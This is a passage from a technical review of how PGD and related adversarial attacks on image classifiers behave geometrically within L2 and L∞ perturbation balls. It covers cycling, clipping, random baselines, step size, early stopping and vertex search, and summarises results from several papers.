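The attack could still end up near the point of the sphere with the lowest loss, where progress along the surface is slow. Deng and colleagues rule this out for small ε by showing that the gradients at any two points of the ball have nearly the same direction. An attack that starts in the interior therefore reaches the sphere on the side the gradients point toward. Below a further threshold for ε, the loss has only one local maximum on the sphere, and PGD finds the highest loss in the ball. The loss is then nearly linear, with one maximum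 and one minimum on opposite sides of the sphere.

### Input scale and later training

Deng and colleagues tested how easily PGD escapes from a bad starting point. They simulated a network with 16 hidden units and two-dimensional inputs, and started PGD from whichever of 10,000 random perturbations was worst for the attacker. They set ε as a multiple of the input scale, which caps the norm of the input. With an input scale of 0.01, the loss had a single best point, and PGD escaped in a few steps even when ε was ten times the scale. At larger scales, the loss had many local optima, and PGD took many steps to escape unless ε was a smaller fraction of the scale. Wider networks generally had more regular loss landscapes.

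They repeated the test on MNIST with a convolutional network that separated odd from even digits. They first ran PGD to lower the loss, which gave the attack a bad starting point, and then ran the attack to raise the loss for 1,000 steps. At an input scale of 0.1, the attack again escaped easily with ε at ten times the scale. At the largest scale they tried, it had difficulty escaping even with ε at a thousandth of the scale. The theorem does not cover this network because it has several layers, but the pattern is the same.

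Deng and colleagues conclude that rescaling images to smaller values could help adversarial training. In the theorem's network, the output depends on the inputs only through the products wᵣ·(x + δ), so halving both the image and the perturbation budget has exactly the same effect as halving the first layer's weights. The finding therefore concerns the size of the initial weights as much as the images.

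The result becomes weaker as the network trains. Deng and colleagues trained the MNIST network adversarially on 200 images at an input scale of 0.1. PGD still escaped easily after a few epochs, but escape was much harder after many. The theorem assumes that the prediction error |y − f| stays above a positive constant everywhere in the ball. The gradient of the loss is 2(f − y) times the gradient of the output, so it vanishes wherever the network predicts y exactly, and training pushes the network towards that state. Deng and colleagues extend the argument to cross-entropy, but this requires a similar lower bound, which a confident, correct prediction nearly violates. They also note that the weights look less and less Gaussian as training continues. The theorem thus explains why PGD ends on the sphere at the start of training, but it is unclear whether the same mechanism still operates in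 a finished network.

### Moving along the faces of the L∞ ball

The surface of an L∞ ball consists of flat faces, and projection clips each coordinate separately. For example, with radius ε = 8 and step size α = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, a three-pixel perturbation at (8, 3, −8) with gradient signs (+, +, −) steps to (10, 5, −10), and clipping returns it to (8, 5, −8). If the signs stay the same, the next points are (8, 7, −8) and the vertex (8, 8, −8). The perturbation moves along an edge of the cube because clipping keeps the first and third coordinates fixed while the second increases.

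A coordinate at its limit stays there as long as its slope keeps the same sign, however steep the slope is. If the third slope turned positive, that coordinate would move to −6 at the next step, but the attack would remain on the norm boundary because the first coordinate is still at 8. An L∞ attack leaves the boundary only when the slope points inward in every coordinate that is at its limit. An L2 attack leaves the sphere when the single radial component points far enough inward.

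The flat faces of the L∞ ball also make the clipped signed step optimal under the current linear approximation. Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024) prove in *Adversarial flows* that no other point in the ε-ball within L∞ distance α of the current point has a higher linearised loss. The same is not true of the L2 step. In the example with δ = (1, 0) and gradient direction (0.6, 0.8), PGD's projected step raises the linearised loss by 0.059, while the best point in the ball within 0.1 of δ, (0.995, 0.100), raises it by 0.077. PGD gains less because part of its step is radial, and projection removes that part.

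Weigand and colleagues use this property to find the limit of L∞ PGD as the steps become smaller and more numerous, with the step size times the number of steps held fixed. The path approaches a continuous curve that stays in the ball and increases the loss as fast as possible with no coordinate moving faster than speed 1. They prove convergence for every Lp norm up to the earliest time the curve could reach the boundary, provided the step and the budget use the same norm. After that time, they prove it only for L∞.

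The result requires a loss whose gradient is Lipschitz, which excludes ReLU networks. It guarantees convergence only for some sequence of shrinking step sizes, and there can be more than one limiting curve. For example, if the loss depends only on the first of two pixels, the second can move at any speed from 0 to 1.

When a coordinate reaches a value where its slope changes sign, the limiting curve can settle there, because a coordinate with zero slope may have zero speed. Real PGD cannot settle there, because each signed step moves the coordinate by the full α unless a cap stops it. The coordinate overshoots the value, reverses and overshoots again.

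### Cycles

Doldo and colleagues found that this back-and-forth often becomes an exact cycle. They illustrate it with an adversarial example that lies outside a two-dimensional L∞ ball, opposite one of its flat sides. To put numbers on such a case, let ε = 1 and α = 0.25, and let the loss rise towards a peak at (1.5, 0.1). At (1, 0) the gradient signs are (+, +), and the clipped step leads to (1, 0.25). There the signs are (+, −), and the next step returns to (1, 0). The attack alternates forever between these two points, which lie on either side of the best allowed point, (1, 0.1).

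The attack in the example has a norm ratio of 1 but has not reached a maximum, because its second coordinate is between the caps and never lands where the loss has zero slope. A smaller step size would let the attack converge.

For one CIFAR-10 image, Doldo and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between successive signed gradients levelled off near 0.7 once the attack had entered a cycle of length two. No gradient entry was zero, so the cosine equals the share of coordinates whose gradient sign stays the same minus the share whose sign flips. A value of 0.7 means that about 85% stay the same and 15% flip. A coordinate whose gradient sign stays the same throughout a cycle can return to its starting value only if a cap holds it in place. So at least about 85% of the coordinates in this perturbation must have been saturated, and the movement took place in the rest.

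The same reasoning helps explain why they saw no cycles in the interior, which they suggested might be due to the volume of high-dimensional balls. If no coordinate is saturated, each of the thousands of coordinates would need as many upward steps as downward ones in every cycle, so a single coordinate whose slope keeps the same sign is enough to carry the attack to the boundary.

PGD with a fixed step size and no randomness after its start always takes the same step from the same point. If it returns to an earlier perturbation, it will repeat the same loop, and if no point in that loop fooled the network, further steps won't either. Doldo and colleagues use this as a stopping rule. Their program stores a hash, a short numerical fingerprint, of every perturbation it visits. It stops and counts the attack as a success if the prediction changes, or as a failure if a hash recurs.

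They tested the rule on 12 robust models with a limit of 1,000 steps per image and α = ε/4. The baseline PGD also stopped at its first success, so the savings come from the cycles. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, was the same with and without the rule on every model.

| Dataset | Models | Reduction in PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 42% for one, 90–92% for the others |
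| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 46%, 95% and 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 2% for two, 96% for two |

Cycling is common but not universal. On the two CIFAR-100 models with almost no saving, PGD seldom returned to an earlier point within 1,000 steps. Some cycles were longer than two steps. Cycles of four or more steps were much more frequent on the CIFAR datasets than on ImageNet, and on one CIFAR-10 image a four-step cycle appeared only after 934 steps.

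Cycles seem to waste computing time more than they make PGD miss successful attacks. When Doldo and colleagues used the steps they had saved to restart PGD from random points, robust accuracy on seven CIFAR models fell by at most 0.34 percentage points. Fixed-step PGD was also a stronger attack on five of the seven models than Auto-PGD, a variant that uses momentum and a changing step size to try to prevent cycles. This contradicts the original claim for Auto-PGD, and some of the gaps exceed ten percentage points, so which attack is stronger remains in dispute.

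### What clipping throws away

After clipping, a coordinate at +8 with a slope of 5 looks the same as one at +8 with a slope of 0.001, so the size of the slope is lost. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that more than half of the coordinates cross the limit during an attack and have to be clipped. They argue that this is why L∞ attacks do worse with the raw gradient than with its sign, since clipping removes most of the information about size that gives the raw gradient its advantage.

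Their alternative, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps an unclipped copy h of the perturbation and updates it by

h ← h + α∇L(x + P(h), y).

The network receives only the clipped version P(h), so every gradient is computed at a point in the ball, but h itself can move any distance outside it. Suppose ε and α are both 1 and a coordinate that starts at zero has slopes of 3, −1 and −1 in three successive steps. Clipping at every step gives the values 1, 0 and −1. Without that clipping, h takes the values 3, 2 and 1, so the network receives 1 each time. Because h keeps the excess from the first step, the coordinate leaves its cap only when later slopes bring h below 1.

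Yang and colleagues tuned the step size of three attacks, then compared their strength by how much each lowered the accuracy of a robust CIFAR-10 model with ε = 8/255.

| Attack | Saturated after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Robust accuracy after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with signs | 31.7% | 74.5% | 86.9% | 43.19% |
| PGD with raw gradients | 24.2% | 47.8% | 59.1% | 44.54% |
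| RGD | 34.5% | 60.1% | 70.6% | 42.88% |

In the figures for signed PGD, coordinates freeze early, with most at a cap by the third step. With raw gradients and clipping, many coordinates stay near zero because their slopes are small.

Yang and colleagues explain the strength of signed PGD by its larger movements, which bring more pixels to the boundary. They support this with a theorem for two-layer ReLU networks that puts an upper limit on the gain from a step, based on how far the perturbation moves. The theorem rules out a large gain from a tiny movement, but it doesn't show that a large movement produces a large gain. RGD is evidence against a simple link between saturation and strength, since its share of saturated coordinates is 16 percentage points lower than signed PGD's and it is still slightly stronger. Even for the same network and budget, the share of saturated coordinates depends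 on the update rule as well as the loss.

RGD's advantage is small at ε = 8/255 and depends on the setting. On one robust ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, RGD reduced robust accuracy to 42.87% at ε = 8/255, compared with 43.23% for PGD, and to 13.37% at ε = 16/255, compared with 14.19%. At ε = 4/255, the three attacks performed about equally. The gap also narrowed as the number of steps rose from 5 to 20, which suggests that signed PGD reaches similar losses more slowly.

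Two attacks can succeed about equally often and still produce different perturbations. Yang and colleagues attacked a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and both PGD and RGD fooled it on more than 98% of images. When they tested the same attacked images on another standard network, a DenseNet-121, PGD's images fooled it 66% of the time and RGD's 80%, so the two attacks had evidently ended in different places within the same ball.

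### Letting the attack leave the ball

Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, go further and let the network receive images from outside the ball during the attack. Their complaint about PGD is that the loss takes no account of the clipping that follows each step. The gradient may keep pointing out of the ball while a successful perturbation inside it lies in another direction. They study targeted L∞ attacks, and their method, CGD, minimises

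w · (classification loss) + (1 − w) · Σᵢ overrunᵢ².

A coordinate's overrun is its distance beyond its limit, or zero if it is within the limits. These limits include the range of valid pixel values. Squaring the overrun makes the inward pull proportional to that distance, so a coordinate just outside its limit is pulled back only weakly.

The attack begins with a random perturbation and one step of size ε in every coordinate. The classification loss then dominates and can carry the image well outside the ball. The penalty alone tended to leave most coordinates within their limits and a few far beyond them, so Lin and colleagues added an outer threshold, which starts between 1.5ε and 8ε depending on the model. The algorithm halves w whenever the image is beyond this threshold, which strengthens the pull back towards the ball. Later the threshold shrinks towards ε. At every step the program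 also clips and rounds a copy of the image and tests whether it fools the network.

In tests on robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, CGD found on average 0.3–1.3% more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD with the same classification loss, and took 11–19% less time. Its advantage was statistically significant in 11 of 16 combinations of model and budget. Most of the progress came from the loss, which Lin and colleagues also designed and which had already improved Auto-PGD by 0.5–12.3% over older losses. The relaxed boundary alone doesn't explain CGD's smaller additional gain, because CGD also replaces signed steps with Adam, an optimiser that uses the size of the gradient, and its threshold was tuned separately for each model.

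RGD and CGD both still use projection, because they clip the final image. Clipping moves any coordinate outside its limits exactly to the nearest limit. A saturated coordinate in the resulting perturbation therefore means that the search ended at or beyond the limit there. Clipping also removes the distance beyond the limit, which would show how strongly the loss favoured going further.

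## What high dimension, step size and stopping rules do by themselves

A perturbation can end on the norm boundary even if nothing in the loss pushes it there. If the gradient pointed in a new random direction at every step, PGD would still reach the surface of the ball, usually within a few steps, and stay there. Measurements of real attacks therefore need a calculated baseline for how the same attack would behave on a loss with no structure.

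### Volume near the surface

In d dimensions, multiplying the radius of a ball by s multiplies its volume by s^d, whichever norm defines the ball. For a CIFAR-10 image, where d = 3,072, a ball of radius 0.999ε has only 0.999^3072, or 4.6%, of the volume of the full ball, and the other 95% lies in the outer 0.1% of the radius. In two dimensions, the outer 0.1% of the radius contains 0.2% of the area.

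A uniformly random point in the L∞ ball has an average norm ratio of d/(d + 1), or 0.9997. But none of its coordinates is exactly saturated, and its distortion ratio is only about 1/√3, or 0.58.

Doldo and colleagues suspect that this effect explains the absence of PGD cycles in the interior. This is doubtful because PGD does not pick points at random. In their experiments it starts at zero, the point furthest from the surface, and the gradient determines every later position. Suppose the loss peaks where every coordinate equals 0.1ε, and the step size is ε/4. Every coordinate then moves from 0 past the peak to 0.25ε and back to 0, and the attack repeats this cycle deep inside the ball in any number of dimensions.

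The volume argument does apply to attacks that start at a random point. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded the full path of PGD on small networks for Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), starting each attack at a point drawn uniformly from the L∞ ball. Ignoring pixel limits, such an attack has a norm ratio near 1 before it uses any gradient. With a step size of ε/4, the first gradient step then saturates about an eighth of the coordinates whatever the loss is, because about an eighth start within ε/4 of the cap they move towards.

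Researchers have also used volume to explain why adversarial examples exist. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point is close to any set that fills half the space, a property called concentration of measure. A small step should then take most images out of their class. The proofs assume that each class is spread fairly evenly over the space of possible images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compared the same pictures at several resolutions. It found that real classes are concentrated in a share of the space that shrinks exponentially as the resolution rises, which undermines that assumption. Adversarial examples still became easier to find at higher resolutions. The paper leaves open whether this comes from geometry and the data or from the networks.

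### Random steps under L2

Suppose an L2 attack starts at the centre of the ε-ball and takes steps of length ε/4, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. By Pythagoras, its distance from the centre after k steps is (ε/4)√k, so it reaches the boundary after 16 steps, compared with four if every step pointed the same way.

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost at right angles. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. In d dimensions, it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072.

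High dimension also keeps the attack on the sphere. A step of length ε/4 at right angles to δ leads to a point at distance ε√(1 + 1/16), or 1.03ε, and projection returns it to the surface. A step ends inside the ball only if its cosine with δ is below −1/8. For a random step in 3,072 dimensions, that is about seven standard deviations from the average, so it practically never happens. With two pixels, 46% of random steps would end inside the ball, so two-dimensional pictures of PGD are misleading on this point.

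Real gradients are not orthogonal. Durgule measured the cosine between successive gradients on two robust models, one trained with ε = 0.1 and the other with ε = 0.2, both attacked with ε = 0.1. At the first step, the cosine averaged 0.758 for the first model and 0.198 for the second, while random directions would give a value within a few hundredths of zero. Durgule's attacks used L∞, but if every pair of gradients in an L2 attack had these cosines, steps of ε/4 would reach the sphere at the fifth step for the first model and the eighth for the second. The sixteen steps that orthogonal gradients would need is therefore slow, and an attack that takes much longer probably has gradients that tend to reverse, as they would around a peak in the loss inside the ball.

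An attack reaches the sphere sooner when gradients are stable, but gradient stability does not measure how vulnerable a network is. The model with the lower cosine kept 68% accuracy under attacks with ε = 0.2, and the other kept 8%. Durgule tested only one small architecture, so the results may not hold for larger networks.

### Random signs under L∞

In the L∞ baseline, each coordinate starts at zero and moves up or down by ε/4 with equal probability at each step, with clipping at ±ε. After four steps, one coordinate in eight has moved the same way every time and is at ±ε. The chance that none of 3,072 coordinates has done so is about 10^−178. The norm ratio therefore reaches 1 at the fourth step, the same step as if the gradient never changed.

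| Steps | Norm ratio | Share saturated, random signs | Distortion ratio, random signs | Distortion ratio, constant signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 12.5% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 23% | 0.62 | 1 |
| Long run | 1 | 22% | 0.65 | 1 |

The long-run values follow from a simple count. A coordinate can take nine values, from −ε to ε in steps of ε/4, and in the long run it spends equal time at each. Two of the nine are caps, so the saturated share is 2/9. The mean square of the nine values is 5/12 of ε², and its square root gives the distortion ratio of 0.65. In general, steps of ε/m, with m a whole number, give

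saturated share = 2/(2m + 1), distortion ratio = √((m + 1)/(3m)).

With steps of ε/10, these figures are 9.5% and 0.61. Pixel limits also change the baseline, especially on MNIST, where a researcher would have to simulate random signs on the actual images.

An L∞ norm ratio of 1 is therefore almost no evidence about the loss, because the ratio would stay below 1 only if the signs kept reversing in every coordinate. The saturated share and the distortion ratio are informative to the extent that they exceed the values random signs would give for the same step size, number of steps and starting point.

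The L2 norm ratio has the same weakness once the attack has taken enough steps, and the gradient at the end of the attack is a better guide. On a structureless loss, the cosine between the gradient and δ would be close to zero. At a maximum on the sphere where the gradient is nonzero, the KKT conditions require a cosine of 1. A large positive cosine means that the attack would gain from a larger budget, and projection alone cannot produce such a cosine. For L∞, the corresponding check is the share of saturated coordinates where the gradient points outward. Random signs would give 50%, and a maximum where none of these coordinates has a zero gradient gives 100%.

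### Step size

Short steps can leave an attack inside the ball for reasons unrelated to the loss. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues restricted PGD to randomly chosen subsets of the input coordinates and measured how often it succeeded at different budgets. With some standard step sizes, their perturbations ended well short of ε, so the attacks effectively used a smaller budget than intended.

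To fix this, they chose the step size by treating the attack as a random walk. They call this assumption almost certainly false, but found it good enough for a rough estimate. Under L2, T orthogonal steps of length ε/√T end at a distance of ε from the start, and they doubled the step length to be safe. For their 16 steps, this gives a step of ε/4, doubled to ε/2. If they had divided ε by T instead, each step would be ε/16, and 16 orthogonal steps would end only ε/4 from the start.

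For L∞, they chose the step so that the largest coordinate of the random walk would reach ε. An ImageNet image has 150,528 coordinates, and a normal approximation puts the largest at about 4.36 standard deviations, which gives a step of 0.057ε before doubling. Sixteen such steps add up to at most 0.92ε, so no coordinate could reach ε without the doubling. With the doubled step, random signs would bring the norm ratio to 1, but they would saturate only about 2% of the coordinates and give a distortion ratio of 0.46.

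Some evaluations still use very short steps. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), which evaluates classifiers of financial images, runs PGD from the clean image with ten steps of ε/10. A coordinate can reach ±ε only if its slope has the same sign at all ten steps. If the signs were random, this would happen in one coordinate out of 512. For an image the size of CIFAR-10's, the saturated share would then be 0.2% and the distortion ratio 0.32, but more than 99% of the time the norm ratio would still be 1. A high saturated share would therefore be strong evidence of stable gradient signs, but a low share is harder to interpret because a single reversal leaves a coordinate at 0.8ε.

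Once their steps were long enough, Godfrey and colleagues found that the success rate of an attack depends almost entirely on one quantity,

ε · (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here dim V is the number of coordinates the attacker may change, dim X is the total number, and the budget is measured in the Lp norm, with p > 1. For L∞, q is 1, so an attacker limited to a tenth of the coordinates needs ten times the budget to succeed as often as one who can change them all. For L2, q is 2 and the factor is √10, or about 3.2. The law held for a small network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet.

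A linear classifier produces the same law. If its output is w·x + b, the smallest perturbation in V that reaches the decision boundary has norm

|w·x + b| / ‖w_V‖_q,

where w_V contains the weights of the chosen coordinates. A random choice keeps, on average, a share dim V/dim X of the sum Σ|wᵢ|^q. Taking the q-th root gives the factor in the law.

Random changes of ±ε would shift a linear classifier's output by about ε‖w_V‖₂, which grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. The observed L∞ success rates instead fit growth in proportion to the number of coordinates, as they should if the signs follow the gradient. A norm ratio cannot provide this kind of evidence about the loss. The scaling law fits less well for L1. Godfrey and colleagues also tested only random subspaces, and an attacker who chose the subspace carefully could probably do better.

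### Stopping at the first success

PGD often succeeds before it can reach the boundary. When Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet50 on ImageNet with ε = 4/255 and steps of ε/4, the prediction changed after a median of three steps. The attack starts at zero, so three steps can move a coordinate by at most 0.75ε. If the attack stops at the first success, at least half of the successful perturbations have an L∞ norm of at most 0.75ε.

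Whether an attack stops as soon as it succeeds depends on the software. Doldo and colleagues point out that the standard PGD implementations in three popular attack libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, do not check for success during the run. They carry out all the steps, so the same attack on the same image would normally end with a norm ratio of 1, even though the network and its loss are the same as in a run that stops early.

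Early stopping also makes a perturbation's position in the ball depend on whether the attack succeeded. On the 12 robust models that Doldo and colleagues tested, the median successful attack took three steps on 11 models and two on the other. The median failed attack ran for 33 to 1,000 steps, depending on the model. A program that stops early in this way would leave at least half of the successful perturbations inside the ball and nearly all the failed ones on its surface. Anyone who pooled the two groups could wrongly conclude that reaching the boundary makes an attack less likely to succeed.

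The norm ratio also depends on where the attack starts. In Durgule's experiments, attacks on the standard model mostly succeeded at the first step, which had length ε/4. An attack that starts from zero perturbation and stops after that step has a norm ratio of 0.25. Durgule's attacks began at random points in the ball, so they would already be at or near the norm boundary after the first step.

### Direction and length

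A perturbation can use the whole budget and still barely change the loss. A random vertex of the L∞ ball has a norm ratio, saturated share and distortion ratio all equal to 1. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example of a linear loss with equal slopes, the best vertex raises the loss by 0.96, but a random vertex typically changes it by only 0.017, up or down, because most contributions cancel.

*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested random directions on trained networks. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For each correctly classified image, they moved along the loss gradient and recorded the shortest L2 distance at which the prediction changed. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations and scaled them to balls with 1, 2, 5 and 10 times that radius. Because of the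 volume effect, nearly all of these perturbations had a norm close to the ball's radius. They counted an attack on an image as successful if any of the 2,000 perturbations changed the prediction.

At equal norm, the random draws fooled the classifier on at most 0.26% of the vulnerable test images for any pair of classes, and on none for many pairs. Sutton and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger perturbations and other datasets. The figures for the first three datasets in the table are medians over pairs of classes.

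| Dataset | 2 times the adversarial norm | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

The percentages in the last column are high largely because of the number of attempts. For two CIFAR-10 images that Sutton and colleagues show as examples, only 4.15% and 0.2% of the individual draws at ten times the norm succeeded.

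They also prove a bound for a flat decision boundary at distance r from the image. A uniformly random point in an L2 ball of radius R ≥ r crosses it with probability at most

½(1 − r²/R²)^(d/2).

For CIFAR-10 and R = 10r, this probability is about one in ten million, so 2,000 draws should fool no more than 0.02% of the images, but the measured figure is about 41%. One likely reason is that the distance along a single gradient is only an upper limit on the distance to the decision boundary. If the true distance were about 60% of the recorded one, we would expect one draw in 2,000 to cross a flat boundary. Curvature of the decision boundary towards the image could also contribute. The experiment firmly supports the claim that random directions are much weaker than adversarial ones, but the flat model underestimates how often random directions work at large norms.

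Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, examined the range between purely random and adversarial directions. For an attack that ends in the unit direction v, Rossolini adds κv to standard Gaussian noise and rescales the result to the norm of the adversarial perturbation. With κ = 0 the direction is random, and as κ grows it approaches v. The average cosine with v is about

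κ/√(d + κ²).

Rossolini's reference value is κ = d^(1/4), which is about 20 for ImageNet and gives a cosine of 0.05. The table shows results for L2 attacks with ε = 1 on 2,000 ImageNet images, with 256 noise samples per image. The last column converts Rossolini's values of κ to cosines. ViT-B is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network and attack | Success of the attack | Noise samples that fool the network at cosine 0.05 | Cosine at which 25% of samples do |
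|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, FGSM | 80.1% | 11.7% | 0.10 |
| ResNet-50, PGD with 20 steps | 99.9% | 5.3% | 0.17 |
| ViT-B, FGSM | 40.4% | 6.2% | 0.27 |
| ViT-B, PGD with 20 steps | 86.6% | 3.0% | 0.29 |

PGD succeeds more often than FGSM on both networks, but noise biased towards PGD's directions is less effective than noise biased towards FGSM's. Rossolini concludes that PGD finds narrow regions of error that random noise of the same size would rarely hit. The PGD steps were ε/4 long, so even random steps would have reached the sphere within the attack's 20 steps, and FGSM uses the full budget by design. The norm ratio would therefore hardly distinguish the two attacks, although the regions around their directions are quite different.

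The contrast looks even sharper for L∞. At ε = 4/255 on ResNet-50, PGD succeeded on every image, while noise at the reference value of κ fooled the network in 1.5% of samples. But the noise is much shorter in L2 than a PGD perturbation with the same L∞ norm. Rescaling Gaussian noise to an L∞ norm of ε gives its largest coordinate a magnitude of ε, and in an ImageNet image that coordinate is about 4.6 times the typical size. The distortion ratio of the noise is therefore only about 0.22, while even random signed steps of ε/4 reach 0.65 in the long run. Part of the gap in the L∞ results thus comes from length, so the L2 results are a cleaner test of direction.

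## Measurements across networks, datasets and norms

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly tested how often attacks end on the norm boundary across architectures and datasets. The evidence comes from papers with other aims, such as more efficient attacks, faster adversarial training or sparser perturbations. Most of these papers describe some aspect of the perturbation's shape, but few report its final norm.

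### PGD on robust models

Several later attacks rely on evidence from a single histogram. Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence against an adversarially trained wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, and plotted the perturbation's coordinates. Most were at +ε or −ε, so they concluded that PGD's solutions lie mostly on vertices of the norm ball. They also report, without figures, that PGD gives similar results on ImageNet.

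The histogram shows that a high share of coordinates are saturated, which is slightly weaker than their conclusion. If 95% of the coordinates in a CIFAR-10 perturbation are saturated, about 154 are not, so the perturbation is near a vertex but not at one. Its distortion ratio is at least √0.95, or about 0.97. The saturated share is also far above the 22% that random signs would give in the long run with steps of ε/4. Yang and colleagues also found a high share, 87% after seven steps, also for a robust CIFAR-10 model.

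Other researchers have applied the finding well beyond robust CIFAR-10 models. *RayS* (2020) cites it as a reason to search only directions that point to vertices when the attacker sees only the predicted label. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) relies on it for the same kind of search. *Square Attack* (2019) similarly reports that successful L∞ perturbations usually have ±ε in every component, and uses this to justify sampling only those values.

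*How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) counts only the vertices of the norm ball when it measures how many L∞ perturbations fool a network, because strong attacks such as PGD nearly always use their whole budget. That doesn't justify counting only vertices, since an L∞ perturbation uses its whole budget when just one coordinate is at its limit, while at a vertex every coordinate is.

### Searching only the vertices

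Moon and colleagues also tested how much weaker an attack becomes if it considers only the vertices. A vertex is a choice of sign for each coordinate, so they describe it by the set S of coordinates at +ε, with the rest at −ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 2^3072 such sets, far too many to try. Their local search adds a coordinate to S or removes one whenever that raises the loss, and stops when no single change does.

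If the loss is linear, the search stops at the best vertex, because the best sign for each coordinate doesn't depend on the others. If the loss is curved, the search can stop at a worse vertex. Suppose ε = 1 and the loss is δ₁δ₂ + 0.1(δ₁ + δ₂). At (−1, −1) the loss is 0.8. Changing either sign alone lowers it to −1, but changing both raises it to 1.2. The algorithm handles this particular case by also testing the opposite vertex at the end.

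Moon and colleagues prove a guarantee for submodular functions, where adding a given coordinate to S raises the loss less as S grows. If the loss is also never negative, the better of the final vertex and its opposite reaches at least a third of the highest loss. They show with a small example that real losses can violate submodularity. For a linear two-class classifier with loss log(1 + e^(δ₁+δ₂)), moving the first coordinate from −1 to +1 raises the loss by 0.57, and then moving the second raises it by 1.43. The second increase is larger because the loss is convex. Convexity therefore guarantees a maximum at a vertex but also makes the best vertex harder to find with a guarantee, so Moon and colleagues rely on a weaker bound for functions that are nearly submodular.

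On 100 random images, with the same robust model and budget as in the histogram, local search reached slightly higher losses than PGD. Greedy insertion, a simpler method that only adds coordinates to S, performed about as well as PGD.

Because the search always ends at a vertex, only the loss it reaches is evidence about the network. That loss shows that this model has high-loss vertices and that an algorithm can find them without gradients or projection. This counts against the idea that PGD ends near vertices only because of clipping. It doesn't rule out points inside the ball with equally high loss, because Moon and colleagues compared the vertices only with PGD, which also ended close to vertices. Their test also used a robust model, where the loss is closest to linear.

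Many vertices also seem to give successful attacks. To save queries, the full attack first gives large blocks of neighbouring pixels a common sign, then splits each block into four and searches again. Most attacks succeed in the early rounds, when the search has covered only the tiny fraction of vertices whose signs are constant within each large block. On the robust CIFAR-10 network, the attack succeeded about as often as PGD in some settings, although it needed more evaluations of the network.

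### Frank-Wolfe attacks on standard and robust models

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts give the clearest comparison between standard and robust models. They trained each of three architectures twice on CIFAR-10, once on clean images and once on images attacked with ten steps of PGD, then attacked every model with 20 steps of L∞ Frank-Wolfe at ε = 8/255. The L∞ norm of the perturbations was nearly maximal for both kinds of model, but the distortion ratio was close to 1 only for the robust models. This held for all three architectures.

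Their first theorem explains what the distortion ratio measures. A Frank-Wolfe perturbation is a weighted average of the vertices that the attack has aimed at. Write sₗ for the vector of gradient signs at step l, counting from zero, and αₗ for its weight in the final average. After K steps,

δ = ε(α₀s₀ + α₁s₁ + … + α_{K−1}s_{K−1}),

and the weights add up to 1. If no slope is exactly zero, every sₗ has squared length d. If two sign vectors differ in a share q of their coordinates, their product is d(1 − 2q), since each agreement adds 1 and each disagreement subtracts 1. The squared distortion ratio is therefore

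Σₗ αₗ² + 2 Σ_{l<j} αₗαⱼ(1 − 2qₗⱼ).

Squaring the sum of the weights gives Σₗ αₗ² + 2 Σ_{l<j} αₗαⱼ = 1, so

‖δ‖₂ / (ε√d) = √(1 − 4 Σ_{l<j} αₗαⱼqₗⱼ).

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts write the same result using the cosine between sign vectors, which equals 1 − 2q, where q is the fraction of coordinates in which the vectors differ. If two equally weighted sign vectors differ in 30% of their coordinates, those coordinates cancel to zero and the other 70% stay at ±ε. The ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is then √0.7, or about 0.84, times the maximum possible in the ℓ∞ ball.

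The weights aren't equal on the usual schedule, γ = 2/(k + 2). Working through the averaging gives αₗ = 2(l + 1)/(K(K + 1)), so in a 20-step attack the first gradient has a weight of 1/210 and the last has 20/210. If any two of the 20 sign vectors differ in the same share of coordinates, the formula gives:

| Share of signs that differ between two steps | Distortion ratio after 20 steps |
|---|---|
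| 0% | 1 |
| 5% | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.66 |
| 50% (random signs) | 0.26 |

A ratio near 1 thus requires very stable signs, and the value for random signs is much lower than PGD's 0.65. The L∞ norm is less informative here too. Even with random signs, a 20-step Frank-Wolfe attack on a CIFAR-10 image would typically have a norm ratio of about 0.86, because at least one of the 3,072 coordinates would happen to keep nearly the same sign throughout. The main finding is therefore the gap in distortion, since the near-maximal norms on both kinds of model are weak evidence.

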